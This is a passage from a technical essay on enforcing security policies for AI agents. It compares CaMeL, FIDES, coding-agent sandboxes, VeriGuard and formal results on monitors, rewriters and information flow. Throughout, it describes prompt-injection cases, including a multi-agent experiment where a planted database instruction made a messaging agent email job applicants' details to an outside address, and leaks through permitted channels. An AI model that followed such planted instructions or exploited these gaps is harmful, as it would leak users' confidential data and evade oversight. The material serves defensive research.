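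CaMeL protects more than TACIT in one respect. TACIT lets ordinary web pages and tool results into the agent's context, where planted instructions can influence the agent. The compiler stops the agent from exceeding its permissions, but not from misusing one it holds, so the agent might email the wrong person through a mail function it needs for its task. CaMeL's labels record whether the recipient's address came from an untrusted source, so a policy can catch this mistake.

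CaMeL relies on the interpreter, the labels that tools attach to their results, and the policy functions. Somebody has to write and maintain those functions. This worries Willison, who says he has trouble thinking through security policies even after two decades in the field. Policies that leave too many decisions to the user also cause the approval fatigue that Meijer describes.

The approach also loses some of the freedom that makes runtime enforcement attractive. Odersky and colleagues point out that CaMeL's version of Python has no recursive or user-defined functions. If a CaMeL program calls an outside tool, the interpreter can label the result but can't track the data inside the tool.

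Tracking values correctly is difficult even inside the interpreter. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a gap in how CaMeL handles conditions that depend on a secret. When the program takes a branch, CaMeL updates the labels of the variables that change there. A variable that would have changed in the other branch keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. An interpreter that follows only one branch can miss this, while a static checker can examine both. They also found that CaMeL doesn't track the software that retries failed programs, so repeated attempts can leak information through whether the policy blocked them.

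These findings don't rule out taint tracking in general. Garby and colleagues designed a small language for agents, in which every value carries a label, and gave a computer-checked proof that labelled secrets can't influence public results. The proof covers agents that generate and run code, but not what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

### FIDES and labelled conversations

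CaMeL's planner writes its program before it has any tool results, but many agents choose each step after reading the result of the last one. FIDES, a Microsoft system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), attaches labels to these agents' messages, tool calls, arguments and results, and to the conversation as a whole.

A label can state whether data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

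```
report      trusted      readers: Ana, Ben, Carla
email       untrusted    readers: Ben, Carla, Dev
combined    untrusted    readers: Ben, Carla
```

There is no precise way to carry labels through a language model, because any part of its input may have influenced the output. FIDES therefore labels the output as though the model had used everything in its input. Before each tool call, the software can apply two rules:

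- It allows an action with significant consequences, such as sending an email, only if the request and all its arguments are trusted.
- It allows information into a channel, such as a group chat, only if everyone in that channel may read it.

If the call breaks a rule in force, the software aborts the run.

In a simple agent, these rules would soon prevent useful work. One email from a stranger would make the conversation untrusted, and the agent could no longer send anything, like a program stuck in the READ state of the inbox monitor. FIDES avoids this by storing some tool results in variables and giving the model only the variables' names. It does this whenever adding a result to the conversation would make the conversation less trusted or restrict who may read it.

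For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise three recent emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack:

1. The model requests the emails. They are untrusted, so it receives only a name, such as `emails_0`.
2. The model asks a separate model without tools to summarise `emails_0`. The summary goes into another variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The model requests a Slack message to the colleague and gives the second variable's name as the text. The software inserts the summary just before it sends the message.

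The decision to send the message and the choice of recipient come from the user's request, and only the text is untrusted. This call would fail the first rule as stated, because its text is untrusted. But FIDES labels each argument separately, so a policy can require a trusted recipient and still accept untrusted text.

When a task requires the agent to act on what a document says, FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. A planted instruction can then influence only one bit if the answer is yes or no, and a policy may treat this as an acceptable risk. Whether it is acceptable depends on the question, since one bit is enough to decide whether to pay an invoice. Garby and colleagues also object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because an accepted answer looks the same whether it was harmless or a real leak.

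FIDES tracks data that moves into a message or file, but not information that an observer can infer from the order of tool calls. Its guarantee therefore does not cover leaks through timing, or a program that contacts a public website only when a contract contains a penalty clause. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because a stricter rule would block almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential. They also assume that tool descriptions contain no planted instructions.

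### Sandboxes in coding agents

A sandbox can restrict what the agent's program does without interpreting the program or labeling its data. To open a file, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The sandbox gives the kernel additional rules about which requests to refuse. If a script tries to write to a forbidden directory, the kernel returns an error without writing anything.

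Anthropic builds Claude Code's sandbox on existing tools, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Commands can change files in the current working directory but not outside it. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination and prompts the user about new ones. The same restrictions apply to any scripts and programs that a command starts. If a command would exceed these limits, the user receives a notification and can decide whether to allow it.

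This file rule would enforce only part of the contracts policy. It prevents changes outside the working directory, but clause 1 also limits what the program may read, so the sandbox would need another rule for reads. Clause 2 would need a narrower rule that allows writes only to the summary file.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for what a command can do and when the agent must ask for permission. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the network is off by default, and local commands can typically access only the current workspace. OpenAI lists three common approval policies:

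| Setting | When Codex asks |
|---|---|
| `untrusted` | Before it runs any command outside a trusted set |
| `on-request` | When it needs to go beyond the sandbox |
| `never` | It doesn't ask |

Requests to relax the sandbox go to the user by default, but the user can have a reviewer agent handle eligible ones. This reduces interruptions, but the decision may again depend on a language model's judgement.

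The network restrictions also vary in strictness. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one Linux mode that cuts a command off from the network completely and another that forces its traffic through a supervised proxy. In the second mode, a kernel filter blocks direct network calls, so a program can't bypass the proxy by ignoring the proxy settings. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

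A container or virtual machine moves the whole task into a separate environment. OpenAI runs Codex's cloud tasks in containers that can't access the user's computer. Before the agent starts work, a setup phase can use the network to install the software the task needs. For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

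All these sandboxes can check which resources a program requests, such as a file path or a network destination, but not what the data means or where it came from. They depend on the kernel or virtual machine, the proxy and the configuration. They also have to be switched on. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A setting turns this into an error.

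A sandbox may also cover only part of an agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but not the agent's built-in tools, the separate servers that provide additional tools, or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points). To isolate all of these together, Anthropic advises running the entire Claude Code process in a sandbox or container.

When a sandbox blocks an action, the program usually receives an ordinary error. It may handle the error and continue, or stop halfway with some files already changed. The agent can then look for another way to do the task or ask for more access. Unlike a compiler error, a sandbox error can come after the program has made changes.

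### Leaks made of permitted steps

Odersky and colleagues argue that no reasonable sandbox would stop a leak in the contracts example. The agent has permission to read the contracts and to contact the cloud service that runs its model, so the sandbox lets it read a contract and then send the text to that service. The violation is the flow of data from one operation to the other, which the sandbox doesn't track.

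A developer could remove one of the two permissions. With the network off, as it is by default in Codex, a program can't send a contract to an attacker's server. The developer could also split the task between a program that reads the contracts without network access and another that uses the network but can't open the contracts. Splitting the task works only if the second program doesn't need anything derived from the contracts.

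Turning off the program's network access also doesn't block the route that Odersky and colleagues describe. When the program prints a contract, the agent software passes the output to the model, which may run on another company's servers. The agent software makes that connection from outside the sandbox, so the program doesn't need network access. Users who trust the model provider may accept this, but TACIT is designed on the assumption that users don't trust the provider.

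Restricting a program to a list of permitted destinations makes data leaks less likely but doesn't prevent them all. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a manipulated agent can send confidential data in a message that looks plausible. Data can also leak through a trusted company's service. Odersky and colleagues cite a case in which the researcher Johann Rehberger extracted user data through Anthropic's own Files API, a file storage service.

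The objection is therefore correct about sandboxes, but not about all runtime enforcement. The two-state monitor blocks an external email after the program reads the inbox, although either action alone would be acceptable. CaMeL and FIDES can be more selective, since their labels show whether a message contains private data. Odersky and colleagues themselves present TACIT and sandboxes as complementary.

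### Do labels survive inside a model?

Odersky and colleagues make a different objection to CaMeL. They say data loses its taint labels once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary language. A model doesn't carry labels from its input to its output, so if an agent read a confidential contract and summarized it, nothing in the summary would mark it as confidential.

This doesn't happen when a single CaMeL agent carries out one request. The contract never enters the planner's conversation. The reader does receive it, but the interpreter tracks which data it gave the reader and labels the resulting summary accordingly. The label doesn't depend on how the model produced the summary.

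Labels can persist even if the planning model reads the data directly. In FIDES, the conversation takes on the labels of everything in it, and the model's later outputs get the same labels. But the labels become too broad, so a harmless sentence counts as confidential because a contract appears earlier in the conversation. A language by Garby and colleagues can limit this by making a temporary copy of the conversation, letting the model read untrusted text there, and then returning to the original. The answer keeps its label, but the original conversation doesn't acquire it.

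The objection is stronger when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A coordinating agent could call one agent that searched a database and another that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address as well.

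The coordinator and the database agent followed their original plans, but the coordinator inserted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The data lost its labels when it became part of that request, so the messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planner then added a step that emailed the details to the outside address.

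The three agents ran without data policies, so the experiment didn't test whether a stricter configuration would have stopped the email. A rule that recipients must be trusted might not have helped, because the messaging agent's planner had written the outside address into its program. A fixed list of approved addresses would have been more reliable, since it doesn't depend on labels.

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents separately. The receiving planner reads the instructions, but the data arrives in variables it can't read, with the labels still attached. In their benchmark of multi-agent tasks, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separate CaMeL agents, and none with multi-CaMeL. Attacks therefore rarely succeeded through the gap between agents in that benchmark, although an attacker who knew about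 the gap could target it.

A long conversation with one agent could create the same gap. If the software copied the answer to one request into the planner's conversation as plain text, the planner would read untrusted data without a label when handling the next request. Keeping the answer in a labelled variable would avoid this. TACIT does something similar when it keeps a confidential summary in its wrapper from one snippet to the next.

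## The case for giving each check to the stage that can decide it

Meijer argues for proof before execution, but he doesn't expect proof to cover everything and would leave the remaining checks to a runtime monitor. Schneider and colleagues favour the same division. They think static types suit rules that people have agreed on in advance and usually add less overhead during execution, while runtime checks cover the rest.

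TACIT checks one property at two stages and divides another between them. Both the types and the library stop a program from using a file-system capability after its block ends. Either should be enough, so having both helps mainly if one of them has a bug. For file paths, the compiler ensures that the program can reach files only through the library, and the library tests whether each requested path lies inside the permitted directory. Both stages are necessary here, because the program could bypass the library if the compiler didn't restrict it, and could read any file through the library if the library didn't test paths.

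### Summing an array

A loop that adds up an array is a small example of this division. An array is a row of values stored side by side in memory and numbered from zero. If a program asks for position 10 of a ten-element array, it may read whatever comes next in memory, so a memory-safe language must prevent the access. The first version of the loop has a fixed length:

```
a = array of 10 numbers
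total = 0
for i from 0 to 9:
    total = total + a[i]
```

A compiler can use range analysis, which tracks the smallest and largest value that each variable can have:

1. `i` starts at 0 and only increases, so it is never below 0.
2. The loop ends after `i` reaches 9, so `i` is never above 9.
3. The array has positions 0 to 9, so every access is valid.
4. The compiler leaves out the bounds check.

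The second version reads the number of values to add from the user:

```
n = read_number()
for i from 0 to n - 1:
    if i > 9: stop with an error
    total = total + a[i]
```

The analysis can still show that `i` is never negative, but `n` could be any number, so the compiler has to keep a check on the upper limit. If the user enters 4, the check passes four times and the program finishes. If the user enters 12, the program adds ten values and stops at the eleventh.

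A programmer can also test `n` before the loop:

```
n = read_number()
if n > 10: stop with an error
for i from 0 to n - 1:
    total = total + a[i]
```

After this test, the analysis can conclude that `n` is at most 10 and `i` at most 9, so the loop needs no further checks. Schneider and colleagues point out that adding a runtime check makes the static proof succeed, because the check guarantees the fact the analysis couldn't establish.

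The program also fails earlier. This makes little difference when the loop only adds numbers, but if each pass sent an email, the second version would send ten before stopping and the third would send none. A compiler can't always move a check earlier like this, since someone may want the first ten emails to go out.

More expressive types can reduce the number of checks left for run time. Schneider and colleagues describe type systems that record the range of a value, which makes many bounds checks unnecessary, but programmers must add annotations, such as facts that remain true on every pass through a loop. A type system can require the program to test a number entered by a user before using it, since no type system can predict what that number will be.

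### Java, WebAssembly and eBPF

When the Java virtual machine loads a compiled program from an untrusted source, a verifier checks that each instruction receives values of the right type and that the program respects access restrictions. The virtual machine leaves array bounds checks until execution, although its compiler can remove any that range analysis shows to be unnecessary.

Java also checks some values that it stores in arrays:

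```
Object[] items = new String[1];
items[0] = 5;
```

The first line treats an array of text as an array of general objects. The second tries to store a number in it. Both lines compile, but the virtual machine stops the second with an error. Java's designers could have avoided this runtime check by forbidding the first line. Meijer cites this feature, called array covariance, as a case where it makes sense to accept a runtime check in return for a simpler language.

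WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, has a coarser memory check. Before a program runs, a validator checks that every instruction is correctly typed and every jump has a permitted destination. The program keeps most of its data in one block of memory, which can grow during execution. It computes memory addresses as ordinary numbers, so the validator can't determine whether they will fall inside the block. If the program tries to read or write outside the block, the runtime traps, meaning it stops execution and returns control to the surrounding application. The runtime also traps if the program calls a function through a table entry that is missing or has the wrong type.

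These checks protect the surrounding application, but they don't protect one part of the program's data from another. If someone compiled the unchecked array loop from C to WebAssembly, position 10 would probably still lie inside the block, so the program would read an unrelated value and continue. This is one reason to treat WebAssembly as a sandbox, as Odersky and colleagues do.

Linux requires more proof from eBPF programs, which users load into the kernel to filter network traffic, trace activity or enforce security rules. An ordinary mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a verifier examines each program before the kernel accepts it. The verifier simulates the program's possible paths and tracks whether each value is a number or a pointer (a memory address), as well as the range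 of values each number could have. The program must release all locks and allocated memory before it exits, whichever path it takes.

Where safety depends on a value that isn't available yet, the verifier requires the program to contain the check itself. The Linux kernel's documentation page *eBPF verifier* gives an example in which a program reads two bytes of a network packet. In simplified form:

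```
if data + 14 > data_end: return
read the bytes at data + 12 and data + 13
```

Here `data` is the start of the packet and `data_end` is the position just after its last byte. The verifier can't determine how long a future packet will be. But if execution continues past the first line, the packet has at least 14 bytes, so the second line is safe. Without the comparison, the verifier would reject the program. Similarly, a lookup in a shared data structure may find nothing, so the program must test the result before using it as a pointer.

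The kernel handles a few failures during execution, such as invalid reads through pointers that the verifier can't fully check beforehand. It prepares a table of the instructions that might fail this way. If one tries to read an invalid address, the kernel supplies zero instead of crashing, and the program continues. This protects the kernel, but the program may compute a wrong answer because it can't distinguish that zero from real data.

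| System | What it checks before execution | What remains for execution | If a runtime check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Types and access restrictions | Array positions and some array stores | The program receives an error, which it can handle |
| WebAssembly | Types and jump destinations | The memory block's limits and calls through tables | Execution stops |
| eBPF | Types, value ranges, release of resources and termination | Comparisons in the program, and reads through untrusted pointers | The program takes another branch, or a failed read returns zero |

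Requiring more proof makes a checker reject more harmless programs. The eBPF verifier follows a loop pass by pass, and a branch inside the loop can multiply the number of paths until the verifier reaches its limit and rejects the program. Gbadamosi and colleagues call this a major limitation. For loops of unknown length, the verifier accepts iterator functions that the kernel guarantees will eventually end the loop. The verifier then doesn't have to prove that the loop ends, but it must still prove that each pass is safe.

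A checker can also use more information when the program loads than when a developer compiles it. An eBPF program may contain separate branches for different kernel configurations, and the verifier can read the machine's configuration and remove branches that will never run there. Similarly, an agent's program usually runs moments after the model writes it, so a checker can look up the permitted directories and the user's current contacts. It can rely on them provided they don't change before the program uses them.

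### Adding checks to an untrusted program

An untrusted program may lack a check that the policy requires. A program rewriter inserts the missing check automatically. Schneider and colleagues call the result an in-lined reference monitor, because the monitor becomes part of the program instead of running beside it. The policy specifies which operations matter, what the monitor must record about earlier ones, and what code should run when one occurs. The rewriter can enforce two policies by processing the program twice.

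For the rule "no external email after reading the inbox", a rewritten program might look like this, with the inserted lines marked:

```
state = READ                                     # inserted
messages = fetch_inbox()
summary = summarise(messages)
if state == READ and is_external(address):       # inserted
    stop()                                       # inserted
send_email(to=address, text=summary)
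```

Static analysis can simplify these checks. In this program, `state` is always `READ` by the time the program sends the email, so the rewriter can remove that part of the condition and test only the address. If the program hard-codes an address inside the company, the rewriter can remove the whole check. It can also remove the check from a program that never reads the inbox.

Removing checks saves time but makes the rewriter more complicated, and a mistake in its analysis could lead it to remove a check that the policy needs. Schneider and colleagues suggest the same remedy as for compilers, which is to have the rewriter attach evidence that a smaller checker can verify. The evidence here is a list of the code the rewriter added and the reason it removed each check.

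An in-lined monitor also needs protection from the program around it. If the program can write anywhere in memory, it can change `state` back to `NOT READ`. If it can jump to any instruction, it can skip the check and run `send_email`. The email rule therefore depends on lower-level guarantees, including array bounds checks, since a write past the end of an array could overwrite `state`.

Schneider's two prototypes got this protection in different ways. The prototype for Intel's x86 machine code used software fault isolation, which adds checks to keep a program's reads, writes and jumps inside assigned regions of memory. It worked with the output of one compiler, whose conventions made isolation easier to enforce. The Java prototype relied on the virtual machine's type safety, which prevented the program from naming the monitor's variables or jumping into the middle of the monitor's code.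 Policies for the Java prototype also had to forbid reflection and loading new classes during the run, because a program could use either to get around the monitor. TACIT's safe mode bans reflection for a similar reason.

The prototypes also showed that high-level rules are hard to express in terms of machine code. x86 code doesn't explicitly mark functions, so whoever wrote a policy had to recognise function calls from patterns of instructions, which Schneider and colleagues found awkward and error-prone. An agent's program is easier to rewrite in this respect because it usually arrives as source code that calls tools by name. But anyone relying on a source-code rewriter also has to trust the compiler or interpreter that processes its output.

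### TACIT's runtime checks

TACIT needs its path test because programs often build file names while they run. A program might open the contracts directory, read a list of file names from an index and request each file. The compiler can confirm that the program holds a capability for the directory, but it can't check what the index will contain. If an entry leads outside the directory, only the library's path test can catch it.

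TACIT also deals with exceptions at run time, since an error can itself reveal information. Suppose a function inside `map` divides a contract's total penalties by the number of penalty clauses. If the contract has no such clauses, the division fails, and an uncaught error would reveal this to the agent. In the design Odersky and colleagues describe, the function returns a `Try` value, which holds either a result or a failure and can stay inside the wrapper. The compiler prevents exceptions from carrying capabilities. In Scala 3, early returns and breaks that leave a function are exceptions too, so `Try` also contains those.

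Showing the agent asterisks in place of a secret also depends on both stages. The types keep the secret wrapped until the program prints it. The runtime then sends the redacted output to the agent on one channel and the real output to the user's terminal on another.

The library could enforce other rules that types can't express. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding limits on how often an agent uses a tool, records for later audits, and controlled release of confidential data, but they leave these for future work. The library could then enforce the limit of ten emails per session with a counter. This works only if every email passes through the counter. The compiler can guarantee that for the agent's own code by rejecting any program that tries to send email another way, but an administrator would still have to ensure that none of the permitted outside commands can send email.

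### VeriGuard and the verified monitor

TACIT checks the agent's program beforehand and relies on people to write the runtime checks correctly. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) instead verifies the code that makes the runtime decisions, so it also works for agents that choose one action at a time instead of writing a complete program.

Before the agent starts, VeriGuard prepares a policy in several steps:

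1. A language model receives a security request in ordinary language and a description of the agent. It writes a policy function in Python and a set of formal conditions that the function must meet.
2. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user to resolve them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation.
3. The system generates tests and has the model revise the function when one fails.
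4. Nagini, a static verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Miculicich and colleagues write the property that Nagini must prove as a Hoare triple:

```
{C_pre}  p  {C_post}
```

Here `p` is the policy function, `C_pre` its preconditions and `C_post` its postconditions. A policy for the inbox rule could look like this:

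```
def allow_email(inbox_read, is_external):
    return not (inbox_read and is_external)

C_post: if inbox_read and is_external are both true, the result is False
```

This function needs no precondition beyond its input types. A verifier can prove the postcondition for all four input combinations without information about which emails the agent will try to send.

While the agent works, VeriGuard intercepts each proposed action and runs the policy function before allowing it. The computationally heavy proof is done once, and each later decision requires only a call to the function. But VeriGuard uses a language model to extract the function's inputs from the agent's data. If the agent has read the inbox but the model's output indicates otherwise, `allow_email` returns `True` and the email goes out. The proof is still valid, because it covers only what the function does with its inputs, not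 whether they are correct.

Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that combining a model with fixed code in this way may miss sophisticated attacks, and that users must check whether the generated conditions express what they intended. Their experiments don't establish how much the proof contributes, because when they added the components one at a time, the rate of successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. The proof also covers inputs that the test attacks may never have produced, but the benchmark couldn't measure that benefit.

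The system also needs a response when the function rejects an action. VeriGuard can end the whole task, block the action, stop only the offending tool call, or explain the violation to the agent and prompt it for a new plan. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, prompting for a new plan preserved much of the agent's usefulness but let 11.9 per cent of attacks succeed, because the agent could still carry out the unsafe action. When VeriGuard also stopped the offending tool call, almost no attacks succeeded and the agent completed about 63 per cent of its tasks, compared with about 45 per cent when VeriGuard only stopped the call.

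A more reliable version could use ordinary code to obtain the inputs where possible. An email's recipient is already a named argument in the tool call, and a two-state monitor can record whether the agent has read the inbox. Miculicich and colleagues chose a language model because an agent's data may be unstructured and fixed code would make the system less flexible. The inbox rule doesn't need that flexibility, and using ordinary code instead would prevent planted instructions from causing a model to misreport the inputs.

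## Which policies can be decided from program text

A verifier can check a function like `allow_email` completely because the function has only four possible inputs. An agent's program may read any amount of data and loop any number of times, and for some questions about such programs, no procedure gives the correct answer for every program. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish on a given input.

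The same is true of forbidden actions. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that always gives an answer, accepts every program that never writes to the boot sector, and rejects every program that might. An agent could then write this program, which passes its own text to the checker:

```
if checker(my_own_text) == ACCEPT:
    write(boot_sector)
```

Suppose a checker is meant to reject any program that writes to the boot sector, and a program runs that checker on its own text. The program writes to the boot sector if the checker accepts it and does nothing if the checker rejects it. Either answer is therefore wrong, however fast the computer running the checker is.

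This difficulty also arises with programs that don't refer to the checker. If a program carries out a long calculation and then writes to the boot sector, the write happens only if the calculation finishes, so a checker that could always predict whether the write happens would solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this to every property that depends only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, the property is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `write`, or of how it runs, such as how many steps it takes.

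These results rule out a checker that is right about every program, but many programs, such as the contracts program, are easy to judge.

### Exact checks and the boot sector

Hamlen and colleagues use this theory to classify policies by the mechanisms that can enforce them. In their model, a program has a work tape, which serves as its memory, and a trace tape, which records every event that matters for security. If the first 512 cells of the work tape represent the boot sector, the policy for a program M is:

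```
P_boot(M):  for every input, the trace of M contains
            no write to cells 0 to 511
```

They call a policy statically enforceable if some procedure always finishes, accepts every program that obeys the policy and rejects every program that doesn't. The statically enforceable policies are therefore the decidable ones, which don't include `P_boot`.

Some policies about behaviour are decidable because they set a limit. One of the paper's examples is "the program terminates within 100 steps". A program can read at most 100 input symbols in 100 steps, so a checker can simulate it on every possible input of that length and see whether it stops. But even if there are only two symbols, this takes 2¹⁰⁰ simulations, or about 10³⁰. Clause 4 of the contracts policy, which limits time and memory, is also decidable in principle, but stopping the program when it reaches the limit is much easier.

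### Why monitors can enforce more

A monitor can enforce `P_boot` without predicting what the program will do. It stops the program just before any write to one of the 512 cells.

Schneider worked out what a monitor needs if it can only observe a program and halt it:

1. It must be able to judge each execution separately, because it observes only the current one.
2. Later actions must not be able to repair a violation. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope that the next step will put it right.
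3. Every violation must appear after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have a reason to act.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, so a monitor of this kind can't enforce anything else.

Later work also required that the monitor be able to compute its decision. Policies that meet this condition are called co-recursively enumerable, or coRE. For each such policy, a procedure can eventually identify any program that can break it, but the procedure may run forever on a program that obeys it. For `P_boot`, the procedure runs the program on every input for more and more steps until it finds a forbidden write.

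Every decidable policy is also in coRE, since a monitor could run the static check as soon as the program loads. In this model, monitors are therefore strictly more powerful than static checks. This assumes that both have the same information. Hamlen and colleagues note that if the static check receives source code and the monitor receives only compiled code, which lacks some of the source's information, each may be able to enforce policies that the other can't.

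### A correction about monitors

Hamlen and colleagues showed that coRE includes policies that monitors cannot enforce. Researchers had previously taken it to be exactly the class of policies that monitors can enforce.

A monitor's response to a violation can break the policy it is meant to enforce. For example, a monitor that can respond only by terminating programs can't enforce a policy that forbids them to terminate.

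The other reason is that a monitor may detect a violation too late. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back or stop the program from using it. When a program declares that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next program. The policy forbids a program from using the resource after that declaration. A monitor can detect a forbidden use when it happens, but by then two programs may be using the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when the program declares that it has finished, whether it could ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem.

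The corrected description relies on program rewriting, the method that produces in-lined monitors. A rewriter R must always finish, and for every program M it must meet two conditions:

```
1.  R(M) obeys the policy.
2.  If M already obeyed the policy, R(M) is equivalent to M.
```

One definition of "equivalent" is that both programs produce the same output for every input. For `P_boot`, the rewriter can insert a test before each step so that the program stops if that step would write to the boot sector.

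Hamlen and colleagues argue that monitors can enforce the policies that are both in coRE and enforceable by rewriting. They prove that, under certain assumptions about equivalence, a monitor for such a policy can block every violation before it happens without interfering with programs that obey the policy.

Rewriting can also enforce some policies that no monitor can. For example, an administrator may want untrusted programs to behave as if a certain file didn't exist. To detect a violation, a monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, which may never finish. A rewriter can instead change the program so that directory listings leave out the file. Programs that would have ignored the file then behave as before, and the rest can no longer react to it, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine which kind it was given.

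| Policy | Exact static check | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program terminates within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| It behaves as if the secret file didn't exist | No | No | Yes |
| It halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

The last two rows of the table depend on what counts as equivalent. The table doesn't show how long each decision takes, because the model requires only that the time be finite.

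### Monitors that can postpone actions

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones, which they modeled formally as edit automata (*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, 2005).

Suppose every group of database changes must end with an entry in an audit log. This isn't a safety property, because the program breaks the rule when it makes the first change and repairs the violation when it writes the log entry. A monitor that can only halt programs would have to block the first change, since the program might stop before it writes the entry. An edit automaton can hold the changes back:

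| The program requests | Reply to the program | What reaches the database and log |
|---|---|---|
| Change record A | Success | Nothing |
| Change record B | Success | Nothing |
| Write the log entry | Success | Both changes and the log entry |

If the program stops after the second request, the database stays as it was. Databases use the same idea for transactions.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce policies they call infinite renewal properties, provided that doing nothing complies and the monitor can compute whether any finite execution complies. Under such a policy, an endless execution complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. All safety properties and the audit rule meet this definition.

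A monitor that holds back a program's actions until it is safe to release them can't enforce a rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed if there are several resources. A program could always open another resource before closing the previous one. It would eventually close each resource, but at least one would always be open after the start, so the monitor could never safely release the actions it was holding.

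This method works only for actions that the monitor can postpone without the program noticing. Ligatti and colleagues give email as an example where it fails, because a monitor can't simulate sending a message, wait for the reply, and then block the message. Many actions that make agents useful, such as sending messages and making payments, have this problem because they depend on a response from someone outside the system.

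### Actions that a monitor can't prevent

Basin, Jugé and colleagues considered another limitation in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). Some actions are controllable, meaning a monitor can prevent them, while others are only observable. For example, a monitor can record that a second has passed, but it can't stop the clock.

They compare two policies:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time.
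- After a request, the system must deliver within three units of time.

Suppose one policy requires a minimum wait before a login, and another requires a response within three clock ticks of a request. Both are safety properties, because each violation happens at a definite moment. A monitor can enforce the first by blocking logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce the second, because the fourth tick breaks the policy if no response has arrived, and the monitor can't prevent that tick.

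Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold. Actions the monitor can observe but not prevent must never cause a violation, the monitor must be able to compute whether the execution so far can still comply, and the policy must allow a system that hasn't yet done anything. A monitor can therefore stop the contracts program from acting after its time limit, but it can't guarantee that the program delivers a summary before the limit.

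If a finite-state automaton describes a policy, a computer can determine whether the policy is enforceable and, if it is, construct a monitor to enforce it. No procedure can determine enforceability for every policy described by a pushdown automaton, which has an unlimited stack as memory.

### Why information flow involves several executions

None of these monitors can enforce an information-flow policy exactly, because no test of a single execution can define one. Consider a program that reads a secret bit and outputs a random bit. It has four possible executions:

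| Execution | Secret | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

The output reveals nothing about the secret, so the program obeys the policy. A second program can produce only executions A and D, so it always outputs the secret. If the policy were a test that each execution had to pass, A and D would both pass, since they were acceptable in the first program. The second program would then pass too, even though it leaks the secret. Schneider makes the general argument that a set of executions can satisfy an information-flow policy while a subset of it does not.

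A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter safety property, as the inbox monitor does.

### Leaks through branches

A program can leak a secret without copying it. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (2010), contrast two short programs:

```
public = secret              # explicit flow

if secret: public = 1        # implicit flow
```

The first copies the secret into a variable that an attacker can read. The second assigns only the constant 1, but if `public` starts at 0, it ends up as 1 when the secret is true and stays 0 when the secret is false. An attacker who reads `public` therefore learns the secret even when the program assigns nothing.

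Noninterference, the policy that rules out both flows, requires that public outputs not depend on secret inputs. Testing it means comparing two executions that start with the same public data but different secrets. Their public outputs must be the same.

A static checker can prevent the implicit flow by treating everything inside a branch on a secret as secret. It then rejects the assignment to `public`, whatever the secret's value. A monitor can apply the same rule during execution, but it stops the program at the assignment only if the secret is true, so an attacker who notices whether the program stopped still learns the secret.

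Russo and Sabelfeld accept this remaining leak, so their security property is called termination-insensitive noninterference. They argue that an attacker can't use such leaks to learn a large secret in a reasonable amount of time. This is reassuring for a cryptographic key, but less so when the whole secret is one bit, such as whether a contract has a penalty clause.

### Static and dynamic flow checks compared

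If each variable's label stays fixed throughout the program, monitors do well in this comparison. Sabelfeld and Russo, in *From dynamic to static and back* (2009), showed that a purely dynamic monitor can then give the same guarantee as a standard static analysis. The monitor also accepts more. In the following program, `option` is public:

```
if option: output(secret)
else:      output(1)
```

The static analysis rejects the program because one branch leaks the secret. The monitor allows every execution in which `option` is false.

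The result changes if labels can change during execution, as they do in many practical systems. A variable may hold a secret at one point and a harmless constant later, so it makes sense to update its label. Russo and Sabelfeld use a program like this one, where `temp` and `public` both start at 0 and are labelled public:

```
if secret == 1: temp = 1
if temp != 1:   public = 1
output(public)
```

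A simple monitor updates a variable's label whenever the program assigns to it:
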